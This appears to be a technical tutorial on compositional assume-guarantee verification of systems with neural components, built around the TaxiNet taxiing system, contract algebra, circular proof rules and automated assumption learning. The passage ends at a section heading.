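# Compositional assume-guarantee verification of systems built from learned components

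## Systems built from learned components, and why they are verified in parts

Compositional verification is a way to prove that a large system behaves safely by proving something smaller about each of its components. A component is a part of the system with declared inputs and outputs, and the interface is the set of variables through which components are declared to influence one another. For each component, an engineer states what it may assume about the others and what it guarantees in return. This pair is called a contract. The engineer then checks the components one at a time and derives a guarantee for the whole system. The method began with hardware and conventional software, and researchers now apply it to machines that contain neural networks, such as cars that brake for obstacles and aircraft that steer themselves along a taxiway.

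### States, transitions and a taxiing aircraft

A state describes a system at one moment, a transition is a step from one state to the next, and a run is a path through the system's states. A safety property requires that some bad event never happens on any run, while a liveness property requires that some good event eventually happens. If a system violates a safety property, the run up to the moment of failure is finite evidence of the violation. Verifying a safety property therefore means marking the bad states as error states and searching for a path from a starting state to one of them. Programs that do this search exhaustively are called model checkers.

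The running example is TaxiNet, a neural network central to an experimental Boeing system for keeping aircraft on the taxiway centreline. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) divides the system into four components.

| Component | Takes in | Gives out |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor (a camera on the aircraft) | the true state and the surroundings | an image |
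| Perception network (TaxiNet) | an image | an estimate of the state |
| Controller | the estimate | a steering command |
| Dynamics (how the aircraft moves) | the true state and the command | the next true state |

The state consists of the cross-track error, which is the aircraft's distance from the centreline in metres, and the heading error, which is the angle in degrees between the aircraft and the centreline. Boeing's two safety properties are that the cross-track error never exceeds 8 metres in either direction, beyond which the aircraft would be off the taxiway, and that the heading error never exceeds 35 degrees, beyond which the aircraft would be hard to manoeuvre. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) gives an earlier and much stricter Boeing requirement, that the aircraft track the centreline to within 1.5 metres. A system can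 meet the 8-metre limit and fail the 1.5-metre one, so a claim that TaxiNet is safe means little unless it specifies the property.

The dynamics can be very simple. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) treats a version of the problem in which a Cessna taxis at 5 metres per second, and writes the motion over a short time Δt as

p ← p + v Δt sin θ

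θ ← θ + (v/L) Δt tan φ

Here p is the cross-track error, θ the heading error, v the speed, L the wheelbase and φ the steering angle. The controller has no access to the true values of p and θ, so it computes φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ from the network's estimates.

These components form a closed loop, in which the system's actions change the state that it senses next. If the aircraft is two metres left of the centreline and pointing straight ahead, but the network estimates that it is on the line, the rule gives a steering angle of zero and the aircraft harmlessly stays two metres off. If the network instead estimates that the aircraft is two metres to the right, the controller steers further left, and the next image comes from a worse position, possibly one that was rare in the training images. An error rate measured on a fixed set of photographs does not capture this effect, because in operation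 the network's past outputs help determine which images it receives.

Systems that involve chance are usually modelled as Markov decision processes. A Markov decision process has a set of states, a set of actions and, for each state s and action a, a probability distribution P(s′ | s, a) over the next state s′. Most versions add a reward for each step. "Markov" means that this distribution depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones. If a fixed rule picks the actions, the process becomes a Markov chain, a table of the probabilities of moving from each state to each possible next state. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) models TaxiNet as such a chain, with an error state that the aircraft can never leave. The probability of an error within the first hundred steps is therefore the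 probability of being in the error state at step one hundred.

The formalism assumes that whoever picks the actions can see the state, but a robot usually cannot. Mehta, Hazarika and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Unified Robot Learning*, therefore separate the true state from the observations it produces. The robot must act on its history of observations and actions, or on a summary of that history. In the taxiing system, the summary is only two numbers estimated from the latest image.

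### World models

Two trigonometric equations are enough to model the motion of an aircraft rolling slowly down a taxiway. Nobody has comparable equations for a car in traffic or a robot hand in a drawer full of cutlery, so developers commonly use a world model instead, which is a learned model that predicts how the environment changes in response to actions.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, define a world model broadly enough to cover most designs. An encoder turns the history of observations and actions, h, into an internal state z = e(h). A dynamics model takes the current internal state and an action and gives a probability distribution over the next internal state. Many world models also have a decoder, which turns an internal state back into an observation such as a camera image. Others have no decoder. For example, MuZero, which plans by tree search,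 learns transitions, rewards and values in its internal state and never reconstructs its observations.

The parts of a world model correspond loosely to those of the taxiing system. The encoder corresponds to the perception network (image to state), the dynamics model to the motion of the aircraft, and the decoder to the camera (state to image). But unlike cross-track error, whose meaning an engineer fixed in advance, the internal state of a world model generally has no predefined meaning. According to the survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026), it may be an image, a list of unlabelled numbers or a set of symbols. It is awkward to state a requirement about a variable when nobody knows what the variable stands for.

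A world model predicts the consequences of taking a candidate action in a given state. It does not control the system on its own, unlike a controller (called a policy in machine-learning papers), which maps what the system has sensed to an action. A planner can use a world model to compare many candidate sequences of actions before choosing one. Alternatively, engineers can train a controller on runs the world model generates and then discard the model, though the controller may still carry over its errors. Some recent systems share parameters between prediction and control. Wang and colleagues argue for keeping the two functions separate even in these systems, because an unsafe action can come from a bad prediction, a bad choice among good predictions, or several other sources.

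The term "world model" is used loosely. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) uses it for a network that generates the camera image for a given state and lighting. In the vocabulary above, this network is only a decoder, and ordinary equations describe the motion.

### Why verifying the whole system fails

The oldest obstacle to verifying a whole system at once is state explosion. The number of combined states grows exponentially with the number of components. If the cross-track error is divided into three bands (left, centre, right) and the heading error into three, the aircraft has 9 possible positions. The network's estimate also takes one of 9 values, and the controller has 3 commands (straight on, left and right). Described separately, these come to 9 + 9 + 3 = 21 values, but a description of the whole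 system has to allow for all 9 × 9 × 3 = 243 combinations. For five such aircraft on the same taxiway, the separate descriptions come to 105 values, and there are 243⁵ combinations, about 850 billion.

Many combinations never arise in practice, but that only slows the growth. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, built the joint model of TaxiNet's controller and dynamics at seven levels of detail. It had 99 states with 9 positions and 92,709 with 303 positions. All seven published sizes equal n² + 3n − 9, where n is the number of positions. The n² term arises because the model pairs each true position with each possible estimate. The model omits the camera and the network, which are the harder parts of the system.

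Images make the other half far larger. TaxiNet takes colour images of 360 by 200 pixels. Each image consists of 216,000 numbers with 256 possible values each, so the number of possible images has more than half a million digits. Some researchers shrink the image to 8 by 16 grey pixels to make verification feasible, but that still leaves about 10³⁰⁸ possible images.

No tool can check every possible image one by one, so a verifier has to reason about whole sets of images as they pass through the network. The computation this takes depends on the network's size, and perception networks can have millions or even billions of parameters. In *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018) worked with much smaller networks, which advise drones on avoiding collisions. Each has five inputs and 300 hidden units. Every hidden unit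 either passes its input on or outputs zero, which gives up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns of activity, roughly 10⁹⁰. Verifiers can avoid visiting them all, but the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) reports in its review of earlier work that Reluplex, an early exact verifier, needs computation that grows exponentially with the size of the network, which confines it to small regions of the input space. The review also cites a comparison of tools for aircraft collision avoidance, which found none that was both complete and scalable.

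Whole-loop verification is sometimes possible. Akinwande and colleagues verified an entire braking loop (image generator, perception network, controller and car) for 32-by-32 greyscale images. For each of the 10,000 cells in a grid of starting distances and speeds, they either proved the cell safe or showed that it contained a failure. The computation took 1,043 GPU-hours. They then compared perception networks on a colour version, with a limit of about 10 GPU-hours. They verified 55 cells with an attention-based network of 112,000 parameters, and 10 cells with one of 1.73 million. The larger network had less than half the smaller one's error in estimating distance, so in this comparison the more accurate network was harder to verify.

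The remaining obstacle is that a camera has no exact model, and more computing power would not change that. One position of the aircraft can produce a great many images, depending on light, weather and the condition of the lens, and no formula gives the full set. This variation affects accuracy. Watson and colleagues found that TaxiNet's estimate of heading was right for 91.25% of images in a bright data set and 53.87% in a dark one. Nobody can formally define which arrays of pixels show a taxiway from two metres left of its centreline, so engineers train the network from labelled examples instead.

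### What composition offers, and what it needs

In a 2018 paper, Păsăreanu and colleagues argued for verifying these systems in parts. Their approach checks each component with a suitable tool, such as a model checker for the controller and a specialised solver for the network, then combines the results without constructing the joint state space. In the small count above, the work would be closer to 21 than to 243, provided the statements passed between the components stay short.

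A second advantage of a compositional proof is that much of it can be reused when engineers retrain a network, which they do often. Researchers at Berkeley tested Boeing's first version of TaxiNet by simulating the complete system for 30 seconds at a time, and they ran the experiments again when they later trained their own version of the network. With a compositional proof, anything they had established about the controller and the dynamics would still have held, and they would have had to recheck only the guarantee about perception.

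This approach works only if the local guarantees are of the right kind. On their own, TaxiNet's controller and dynamics do not satisfy the 8-metre limit, since a long enough series of wrong estimates will take the aircraft off the taxiway. With perfect estimates, the model checker found no errors. The real network falls between these two cases, and its ordinary test score is not enough to show that the system stays within the limit, because a network that is right on 99% of ten thousand images may be wrong on a hundred in a row.

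The closed loop adds a circularity, because the network's and the controller's guarantees depend on each other. The network's guarantee may hold only for images taken near the centreline, where most of its training images came from, and the controller keeps the aircraft near the centreline only while the network's estimates are good. Deciding whether the two guarantees together prove anything requires an argument about the order of events in time.

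The central question is when local guarantees imply a global one. Answering it for an aircraft with four labelled components mostly means finding suitable statements about each component. This is harder for a world model trained as a single network, because there may be no components to make statements about until someone finds a way to separate them.

### Guarantees about a model and guarantees about the world

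Each of these kinds of proof is about a mathematical model of the system. Whether the proof also holds for the real aircraft depends on how well the model matches it, which has to be measured. For example, the probabilistic analysis of TaxiNet by Păsăreanu and colleagues uses 11,108 images and assumes that they are representative and that the distribution of images stays fixed over time. If the data set contains no images of fog, the calculation is still correct for the model but does not cover an aircraft taxiing in fog.

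The braking study shows how much an image generator can differ from the camera it replaces. In the greyscale benchmark, which Akinwande and colleagues settled completely, the generator comes from earlier work. On a standard measure of structural similarity, where 1 means identical, its images score 0.449 against frames held out from training. They match the average brightness but lose the structure of the scene. The team's own generator for the colour benchmark scores 0.823, but 1,825 of the 10,000 cells in that benchmark remain undecided. The comparison frames come from a driving simulator, so the complete proof applies to a rough imitation of simulated road images. The paper acknowledges that no formal guarantee links the generator to the camera.

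Learned dynamics widen the gap further, because the predicted motion, like the predicted images, now comes from data. A planner can find no violation in any future the world model generates and still choose a dangerous action, if the model omits the event that makes the action dangerous. An engineer can look up the conditions under which a physics-based simulator's equations hold, but the nearest equivalent for a learned simulator is the set of conditions covered by its training data, which may be undocumented.

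## Assume-guarantee contracts and the rules that combine them

### The triple and the basic rule

TaxiNet's controller and dynamics stay within the 8-metre limit only if the estimates are good enough, so any guarantee about them has to carry that condition. Assume-guarantee reasoning writes the component, the condition and the guarantee together as a triple,

⟨A⟩ M ⟨P⟩

in which M is a component, A is an assumption about its surroundings and P is a property. The triple is true if every system that contains M and satisfies A also satisfies P. If M‖E stands for M running together with some other component E, the definition reads

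for every E, if M‖E satisfies A, then M‖E satisfies P.

In ⟨true⟩ M ⟨P⟩ the assumption always holds, so M satisfies P whatever surrounds it.

In *Learning Assumptions for Compositional Verification* (2003), Cobleigh, Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu credit the triple to a 1984 paper by Amir Pnueli. In 1983, Cliff Jones had published a closely related method for programs that share memory, in which each program relies on limits to the changes other programs make and guarantees limits to its own. Both approaches go further than Tony Hoare's logic of 1969, where a precondition describes only the state in which a program starts. Components that run side by side can interfere at any moment, so an assumption has to cover the whole run.

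The simplest rule for combining triples has two premises:

1. ⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨P⟩
2. ⟨true⟩ M₂ ⟨A⟩

Therefore ⟨true⟩ M₁‖M₂ ⟨P⟩.

The proof uses the fact that a component can block some of its partner's behaviour but cannot add to it, because components that run together perform their shared actions at the same moment and their other actions in any order. By premise 2, M₂ satisfies A on its own. Joining it to M₁ only removes behaviours, so M₁‖M₂ also satisfies A. By premise 1, every system that contains M₁ and satisfies A also satisfies P, so M₁‖M₂ satisfies P.

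To check premise 1, a model checker searches the combined behavior of A and M₁ for a violation of P. It does not use M₂ in this check, or M₁ in the check of premise 2. For longer chains, the engineer applies the rule repeatedly. The assumption made for M₁ becomes the property to prove about M₂, perhaps under a further assumption about M₃, and so on until a component satisfies its property without any assumption.

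The rule is also complete, meaning that whenever M₁‖M₂ satisfies P, some assumption A makes both premises true. M₂'s full description is one such assumption, but using it turns premise 1 back into a check of the whole system. The method saves work only if A is much smaller than M₂ and still keeps the facts about M₂ that P depends on. In *You assume, we guarantee*, Henzinger, Qadeer and Rajamani (1998) tried assume-guarantee reasoning on large verification problems and found that it was not an instant solution, because success depended on constructing suitable "abstraction modules", which are simplified stand-ins for the other components.

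### Contracts as pairs

A contract is the assumption and guarantee from the triple, without the component, so an engineer can write it before the component exists. *Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste et al., 2018) sets out the algebra of contracts.

In this algebra a behaviour is one possible history of all the variables, and assumptions, guarantees and components are all sets of behaviours. A component M satisfies the contract C = (A, G) if

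M ∩ A ⊆ G,

so every behaviour of M that meets the assumption also meets the guarantee. The contract places no demand on behaviours outside A. The formulas become simpler if G includes those behaviours from the outset, and from here on it does.

A car that brakes for obstacles is a small example. Let v be the car's speed in metres per second when an obstacle appears, t the number of seconds until the perception network reports it, and d the distance in metres the car travels before stopping. The brakes slow the car by 8 metres per second every second.

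| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Perception network | v ≤ 20 | t ≤ 0.5 |
| Brakes | v ≤ 25 and t ≤ 0.5 | d ≤ 0.5v + v²/16 |

In the brakes' guarantee, 0.5v is the distance the car covers before braking starts, and v²/16 is the braking distance. The composition of two contracts (A₁, G₁) and (A₂, G₂) has

G = G₁ ∩ G₂

A = (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂)

where ¬ stands for all the behaviours outside a set. The formula for G is what one would expect. The formula for A needs the extra term because A₁ ∩ A₂ alone would require the outside world to ensure that t ≤ 0.5, and that is the network's job.

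Assuming v ≤ 20 is enough for the pair. If t ≤ 0.5 as well, both components' assumptions hold and the behaviour lies in A₁ ∩ A₂. If t > 0.5, the network has broken its guarantee, so the behaviour lies in ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂). In both cases the behaviour is in A. The network's guarantee discharges the brakes' assumption about t, and the combined contract is that at speeds up to 20, the car stops within 10 + 25 = 35 metres.

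Refinement is the test for replacing one contract by another. C′ = (A′, G′) refines C = (A, G) if

A ⊆ A′ and G′ ⊆ G,

so the new contract assumes no more than the old one and guarantees no less. Suppose engineers retrain the network, and the new version reports obstacles within 0.3 seconds at speeds up to 22. Its contract refines the old one, and the 35-metre result stands without another look at the brakes. A version that reports within 0.2 seconds, but only at speeds up to 15, does not refine the old contract even though it is faster, because at 18 metres per second it guarantees nothing at all.

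Taking the quotient means calculating a missing component's contract from the system's contract and those of the other components. For example, suppose the car must stop within 31 metres from a speed of 20 metres per second. If the brakes need 20t + 25 metres when the network takes t seconds to report, the network must report within 0.3 seconds. A closely related problem for finite-state components is finding the weakest assumption, which is the least restrictive condition on the rest of the system under which a component satisfies the property.

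Pacti, an open-source tool that Inigo Incer and colleagues released in 2023, automates these operations for contracts made of linear inequalities. It also eliminates internal variables such as t, leaving only variables visible from outside the combined system. The resulting contract may make stronger assumptions about the surroundings, or give weaker guarantees, than the exact formula would. Because v²/16 is not linear, an engineer would first replace it with a linear bound. For speeds between 0 and 20, v²/16 is at most 1.25v, which gives d ≤ 1.75v and again 35 metres at top speed.

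In their 2018 paper, Păsăreanu and colleagues split a traffic-light system in the same way. The system must ensure that whenever the light is red, the car's velocity reaches zero within three seconds. The contract for the brakes and the vehicle is that whenever the network outputs the label "red", the velocity reaches zero within three seconds. The network's contract is that it outputs "red" whenever the light is red, which is much harder to establish. They propose proving this separately for small regions of images, each centred on a group of similar training images that share a label. The proof does not apply outside those regions, so the car also needs a monitor that detects unfamiliar images and switches to a fail-safe action.

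### When each component relies on the other

The basic rule needs at least one component whose guarantee is unconditional, and a closed loop often has none. If M₁ guarantees G₁ assuming G₂, and M₂ guarantees G₂ assuming G₁, it is circular to conclude from these guarantees alone that both G₁ and G₂ hold.

This argument is invalid, as a system with two variables shows. One component sets x equal to y at every instant, and the other sets y equal to x. The first therefore guarantees that x is 0 if y is 0, and the second guarantees that y is 0 if x is 0. But the system can run for ever with x = y = 1, so both components can meet their guarantees without either variable ever being 0.

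The composition formula handles this case correctly. Both assumptions hold when x and y are both 0, and at least one guarantee fails when exactly one variable is 0. The combined assumption is therefore that at least one variable is 0. No outside component sets x or y, so none can discharge this assumption. The error is to treat the two conditional statements as if each had discharged the other's assumption.

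Two changes make the circular argument valid for safety properties. One is a delay, so that each component responds to the previous step:

x(k+1) = y(k) and y(k+1) = x(k).

The other is a safe start, x(0) = y(0) = 0. The contracts now require that if y has been 0 at every step up to k, then x is 0 at step k+1, and the same with x and y exchanged. Both variables then stay 0, by induction. They are 0 at step 0, and if both have been 0 up to step k, each contract's assumption has held, so both are 0 at step k+1. Equivalently, if a guarantee ever failed, every assumption would have held until the first failure, so that failure would break a contract.

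Both changes are needed. If the variables start at x = y = 1, they stay at 1 even with the delay. Without the delay, both can jump to 1 at step 1 even from the safe start, because x = y still holds at that step.

The taxiing aircraft has the same structure. Let R be a set of positions near the centreline. The argument needs three facts:

- The aircraft starts in R.
- From any position in R, the network's estimate is wrong by at most some amount ε.
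- If the aircraft is in R and the estimate is wrong by at most ε, the aircraft is still in R one step later.

It follows by induction that the aircraft never leaves R. The induction needs only one delay in the loop. The network adds none, because it responds to the present image, but the aircraft's motion does, because a steering command affects only later positions. The practical difficulty is finding an R and an ε for which the statements about the network and the motion are both true. A smaller ε makes control easier but makes the network harder to certify.

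In 1981, Jayadev Misra and Mani Chandy put the delay into the definition of a specification for networks of processes that exchange messages. The guarantee holds at the start, and if the assumption has held up to step k, the guarantee holds up to step k+1. Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport generalised this in the 1990s, with contracts in which the guarantee has to outlast the assumption by at least one step. More recently, *Decomposing Formal Specifications Into Assume-Guarantee Contracts for Hierarchical System Design*, a Caltech thesis, examined combinations of component and contract in which both sides have the same form, and found only one that avoids circular dependence. In that combination, each component's output must depend on earlier inputs and not on the current one, and the contract must have the same strict delay.

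Some rules use every component's assumption and still need no induction over time. Păsăreanu, Giannakopoulou and colleagues (2008), in *Learning to divide and conquer*, describe one that treats the components alike. For two components its premises are

1. ⟨A₁⟩ M₁ ⟨P⟩
2. ⟨A₂⟩ M₂ ⟨P⟩
3. every behaviour that violates both A₁ and A₂ satisfies P.

Suppose some run of the system violated P. M₁ satisfies P whenever A₁ holds, so the run must violate A₁, and for the same reason it must violate A₂. But by premise 3, a run that violates both assumptions satisfies P, which is a contradiction. Patrick Maier proved in 2003 that circular rules cannot be both sound and complete. Păsăreanu and colleagues point out that his theorem does not cover rules like this one, whose extra assumptions appear only in the premises.

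### Why the repair fails for "eventually"

Circular reasoning can fail for liveness properties even with a delay and a safe start. In the delayed system above, let both variables start at 0. If y ever becomes 1, x becomes 1 a step later, and if x ever becomes 1, y does too. So "x is eventually 1 if y is" and "y is eventually 1 if x is" are both true, even though both variables stay at 0 forever.

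The induction worked for safety because a broken safety guarantee has a first moment of failure, and every guarantee held until then. A guarantee that something eventually happens can fail without such a moment, because at every step the event could still happen later. The induction therefore has no step at which to identify the component that failed. For example, if two self-driving cars meet at a narrow bridge and each will cross only after the other has crossed, they will never collide, but neither will ever cross.

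Engineers can often avoid the problem by adding a deadline. The traffic-light property above requires the car to stop within three seconds, which makes it a safety property, since observing the car for three seconds can refute it. A circular argument with deadlines still needs a base case. Suppose x becomes 1 by step n if y does by step n−1, and vice versa. Tracing this dependence back leads to step 0, where one of the variables would already have to be 1, but neither is, so the proof fails.

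Ken McMillan published a circular rule in 1999 that does work for some liveness properties. It applies to properties of the form "at every moment, φ", where φ may itself contain an "eventually", such as "the request made now is eventually answered". To prove φ for one component at a given moment, the engineer may assume the other components' properties at earlier moments, but at the same moment may assume only those that come earlier in a fixed order. The order prevents two properties from being used to prove each other at the same moment, as they were in the x = y case.

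### Finding assumptions automatically

For about two decades, people wrote assumptions by hand. This took skill, because an assumption had to be strong enough to keep M₁ from violating P but weak enough for M₂ to satisfy. In 2003, Cobleigh and colleagues automated the search for such assumptions when the components are finite-state machines and the properties are safety properties.

Their method uses L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* learns an unknown set of action sequences through queries and produces an automaton, a finite-state machine that accepts exactly the sequences in that set. Unlike neural network training, this kind of learning uses no training data or statistics. In their method, the unknown set is the weakest assumption, which consists of all sequences of interface actions under which M₁ cannot violate P, and a model checker answers the queries.

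1. L* asks about individual sequences. For each one, the model checker runs M₁ in surroundings that perform exactly that sequence, and the answer is yes if M₁ cannot violate P.
2. L* keeps the answers in a table of beginnings and endings. It treats two beginnings as the same state if no ending tried so far tells them apart. Once every one-action extension of a state matches a state already in the table, L* proposes the smallest automaton that fits the answers.
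3. The model checker tests premise 1 with this automaton as A. If the premise fails, A is too weak. The model checker returns a sequence that A admits and should not, and L* revises its table.
4. If premise 1 holds, the model checker tests premise 2. If that holds too, the proof is complete.
5. If premise 2 fails, M₂ can perform a sequence that A forbids. The model checker replays the sequence on M₁. If M₁ then violates P, the system has a real fault and the engineer receives the run that shows it. Otherwise A was too strong, and the sequence goes back to L*.

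The 2003 paper illustrates this with a communication channel made of two components. Input performs the actions *input*, *send* and *ack* in a cycle, and Output performs *send*, *output* and *ack*. They share *send* and *ack*. The property is that *input* and *output* alternate, starting with *input*. L* first queries the shortest sequences. An *output* at the start would break the property, but a *send* or an *ack* would not, so the first candidate is a one-state automaton that forbids *output* and always allows the other two. Premise 1 fails because Input can then perform *input*, *send*, *ack*, *input* with no *output* in between. After more queries, L* produces a two-state automaton. The first state forbids *output* until a *send* occurs. The *send* leads to the second state, which forbids *ack* until an *output* occurs. Both premises hold for this second candidate, so the search ends.

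The process always terminates. If the smallest automaton for the weakest assumption has n states, L* makes at most n−1 wrong proposals before reaching it, and it often finds an adequate assumption sooner.

Cobleigh and colleagues then applied the method to part of the control software of K9, an experimental Mars rover at NASA Ames. The property concerned the order in which two components read a shared variable. L* proposed four assumptions, the last with five states, and the analysis found that the software violated the property. The largest search covered 464 states, compared with 3,630 for a direct check of the two components together. The method took 8.6 seconds, but the direct check took 0.5. The researchers expected the memory savings to matter more than the extra time.

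A later improvement tries to leave out interface actions that are irrelevant to the property, because tracking them makes the assumption larger for no benefit. In one example from the 2008 paper by Păsăreanu and colleagues, two clients ask a server for exclusive use of a resource. L* finds an assumption with eight states when it uses all eight interface actions, but needs only three states when it uses just the four actions that grant or cancel a reservation. The improved method starts with the interface actions that the property mentions and adds others when they turn out to matter. A proof found with fewer actions is still valid, but a reported fault may be a false alarm. The tool therefore replays each fault with the full interface, and if the fault disappears, it compares the two runs to decide which actions to add.

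### How often decomposition beats checking the whole

The rover results leave it unclear whether decomposition is worth the trouble. *Breaking up is hard to do* (2008), by Cobleigh, George Avrunin and Lori Clarke, examined this question. Dividing a system in the wrong place could make decomposition look worse than it is, so the study considered every way of dividing each system into two subsystems. A system of ten components has 511 such divisions. The study used automatically generated assumptions and two verification tools, FLAVERS and LTSA, the tool from the rover work. It then enlarged the systems by adding copies of repeated tasks, to see whether assume-guarantee reasoning could handle systems too large to check as a whole.

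The method could handle larger systems in only a few cases, and those systems were only a few sizes larger. The study calls these results discouraging. In the 2006 conference version, Cobleigh, Avrunin and Clarke wrote that the finding, which they described as preliminary, "raises doubts about the usefulness" of the method. Hostility seems an unlikely explanation, since Cobleigh had helped invent the automated version. His doctoral thesis, *Automating and evaluating assume-guarantee reasoning*, contains both the algorithm and the evaluation.

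Păsăreanu and colleagues describe the 2006 work more favourably. They report that learned assumptions did better than whole-system checking for most of thirteen properties of two of its systems, a model of a self-service petrol station (Gas Station) and a graphical user interface (Chiron). The two accounts may be compatible, because decomposition can save memory on systems that both methods can handle and still run out of memory at nearly the same system size. But the size limit matters more for verifying systems that are currently out of reach, and the 2006 results on it were poor.

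Their 2008 experiments, which used the smaller interfaces, do not settle the matter. For these, they deliberately chose harder properties from the earlier work and added models of rover software. The table gives the largest version of each system and the next largest version of the Mars Exploration Rover model, in which several users compete for shared resources.

| System | Learned assumptions | Whole system |
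|---|---|---|
| Gas Station, 5 customers | 5.3 MB, 46.9 s | 6.3 MB, 0.8 s |
| Chiron, property 1, 5 artists | 7.8 MB, 6.6 s | 13.4 MB, 1.2 s |
| Chiron, property 2, 5 artists | over 30 minutes | 15.7 MB, 1.5 s |
| Mars Exploration Rover, 5 users | 19.0 MB, 35.2 s | 14.2 MB, 27.7 s |
| Mars Exploration Rover, 6 users | 47.1 MB, 91.8 s | out of memory |

Learned assumptions used less memory in seven of the sixteen cases in this comparison, but whole-system checking was faster in fifteen. The exception was the rover model with six users, where the whole-system check failed and the decomposed one finished in a minute and a half. This was the only case that showed the kind of gain the method is supposed to deliver. The team also improved the method's chances by generating, where they could, every possible order of the components in advance and choosing the one with the smallest interfaces.

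It is less clear how much this matters for systems with neural components. In these experiments, the alternative to decomposition was a whole-system check that usually worked. An aircraft with a camera and a large perception network usually has no such check, so a slow proof in parts may be the only proof available. The dependence on narrow interfaces and short assumptions does carry over. Software engineers can at least choose where to divide a system into modules, and even then, few of the possible divisions helped at scale.

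Other groups represented states or assumptions differently. A year before the first evaluation appeared, Alur, Madhusudan and Nam (2005) implemented L* in NuSMV, a model checker that represents large sets of states as formulas instead of listing them, and reported "significant savings" in computation. A later version of that work also chose the decomposition automatically. *Automated Assume-Guarantee Reasoning by Abstraction Refinement*, by Bobaru, Păsăreanu and Giannakopoulou, replaced L* with a method that starts from a crude simplification of one component and adds detail only where a false alarm shows it is needed. The resulting assumptions may be non-deterministic, so that one action can lead to several states. A non-deterministic automaton can be exponentially smaller than the smallest deterministic one that accepts the same sequences.

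*Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2025) extends the idea to inductive invariants. An inductive invariant is a condition that is true at the start and that every step of the system preserves, as "the aircraft is in R" was in the taxiing argument. Finding one for a large system is hard because every possible step of every component has to preserve it. The paper's method divides the specification into components and searches for a local invariant for each, which only that component's own steps have to preserve. Assume-guarantee obligations then connect the local invariants, so the search deals with several simple sets of transitions instead of the combined one.

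## Contracts for neural perception

The basic assume-guarantee rule has two premises. For TaxiNet, the first is that the controller and the dynamics stay safe when the estimates meet some assumption, which a model checker can test. The second is that the camera and the network produce estimates that meet this assumption. This premise is much harder to check, because even stating it in a form that a tool could use is difficult.

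A contract requiring the network to read every image correctly would need an exact model of the camera, and none exists. In *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) write that the set of images a camera could produce in a given state is impossible to characterise formally. Researchers can define other conditions over pixels, but these do not require the reading to be correct. Local robustness, for example, requires only that the output stay nearly the same when an image changes slightly. A network can therefore be locally robust even if it places the aircraft on the wrong side of the centreline, provided it still does so when a few pixels change.

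The output is far easier to describe than the input because it is only two numbers with known meanings. A contract can therefore specify which estimates are acceptable in each true state without mentioning images. It can also accept many wrong estimates, because the controller often still gives the right command. Researchers work out which errors are harmless in two main ways. They can calculate the weakest assumption from the controller and the dynamics, ignoring the network, or they can start from the network's measured errors and look for a bound that covers them and still keeps the loop safe.

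### The weakest assumption about a network

In their 2023 work on assumption generation, Păsăreanu and colleagues split TaxiNet into M₁, which contains the controller and the dynamics, and M₂, which contains the camera and the network. Their interface consists of updates to the true position, which M₂ reads, and estimates, which M₁ reads. The algorithm constructs the assumption directly from M₁ and the property, without the queries that L* needs.

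1. Join M₁ to an error automaton, a machine that follows the run and enters an error state as soon as the property fails. The estimates may take any value at any moment.
2. Hide every action outside the interface. Steering commands, for example, become silent steps.
3. Propagate the error backward. If a silent step or an update of the true position can lead from some state to the error state, treat that state as an error too, because no network could prevent the failure from there. After this step, only an estimate can lead into error.
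4. Determinise the result. With some actions hidden, the same visible sequence can lead to several states, so the algorithm groups these into one set. If the set contains an error, the whole set counts as an error.
5. Complete the automaton by adding a sink state for all sequences that M₁ never performs. The assumption places no restriction on them.
6. Remove the error state and every transition into it. The remaining automaton is the weakest assumption.

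If the assumption covers the full interface, a perception system satisfies the assumption exactly when the whole system is safe. This result also holds for networks not yet trained. Because step 1 allows arbitrarily wrong estimates, the result covers fog, dirty lenses and images that an attacker has altered.

The coarsest version of TaxiNet shows what such an assumption contains. It divides position into three bands, with boundaries 2.7 metres either side of the centreline, and heading into three, with boundaries at about 11.7 degrees. Each of the three commands corresponds to three of the nine possible estimates. The aircraft can reach seven of the nine combinations of position and heading. The published code gives the following tolerances.

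| True position | Commands that keep the aircraft safe | Acceptable estimates, out of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| On the centreline, heading straight | any | 9 |
| On the centreline, heading left | straight, right | 6 |
| On the centreline, heading right | straight, left | 6 |
| Left of it, heading straight | straight, right | 6 |
| Right of it, heading straight | straight, left | 6 |
| Left of it, heading left | right | 3 |
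| Right of it, heading right | left | 3 |

Păsăreanu and colleagues turn entries like these into rules about single images, which they call local specifications. The one for the last row applies when the aircraft is between 2.7 and 8 metres right of the centreline and points between 11.7 and 35 degrees to the right. The network may then report that the aircraft is

- on the centreline, heading right,
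- right of the centreline, heading straight, or
- right of the centreline, heading right.

Only the last of these is correct, but the rule accepts all three because the controller turns left in each case. A tester can check the rule on any labelled photograph, without a sequence of images. A network that always obeys the local specifications also satisfies the assumption. The team reports that its industry partner uses these specifications to help write requirements for the network.

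The assumptions are much smaller than M₁. When the team stated them over the estimates alone, the assumption for the coarsest grid had 7 states, compared with 99 for M₁. For the finest grid, it had 301 states, compared with 92,709, and took 81.5 seconds to compute on a laptop. On all seven grids, the assumption has two fewer states than there are positions, so it grows linearly with the number of positions. But the algorithm still has to build M₁, so a complicated controller would cause state explosion again. The team also used only three heading bands on every grid.

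The grid itself adds some pessimism. In the coarsest model, an aircraft that is in the right-hand band and heading right leaves the taxiway if it goes straight for one more step. That may be true at 7.9 metres from the centreline, but at 3 metres the aircraft would still have plenty of room.

### Bounds fitted to the network's errors

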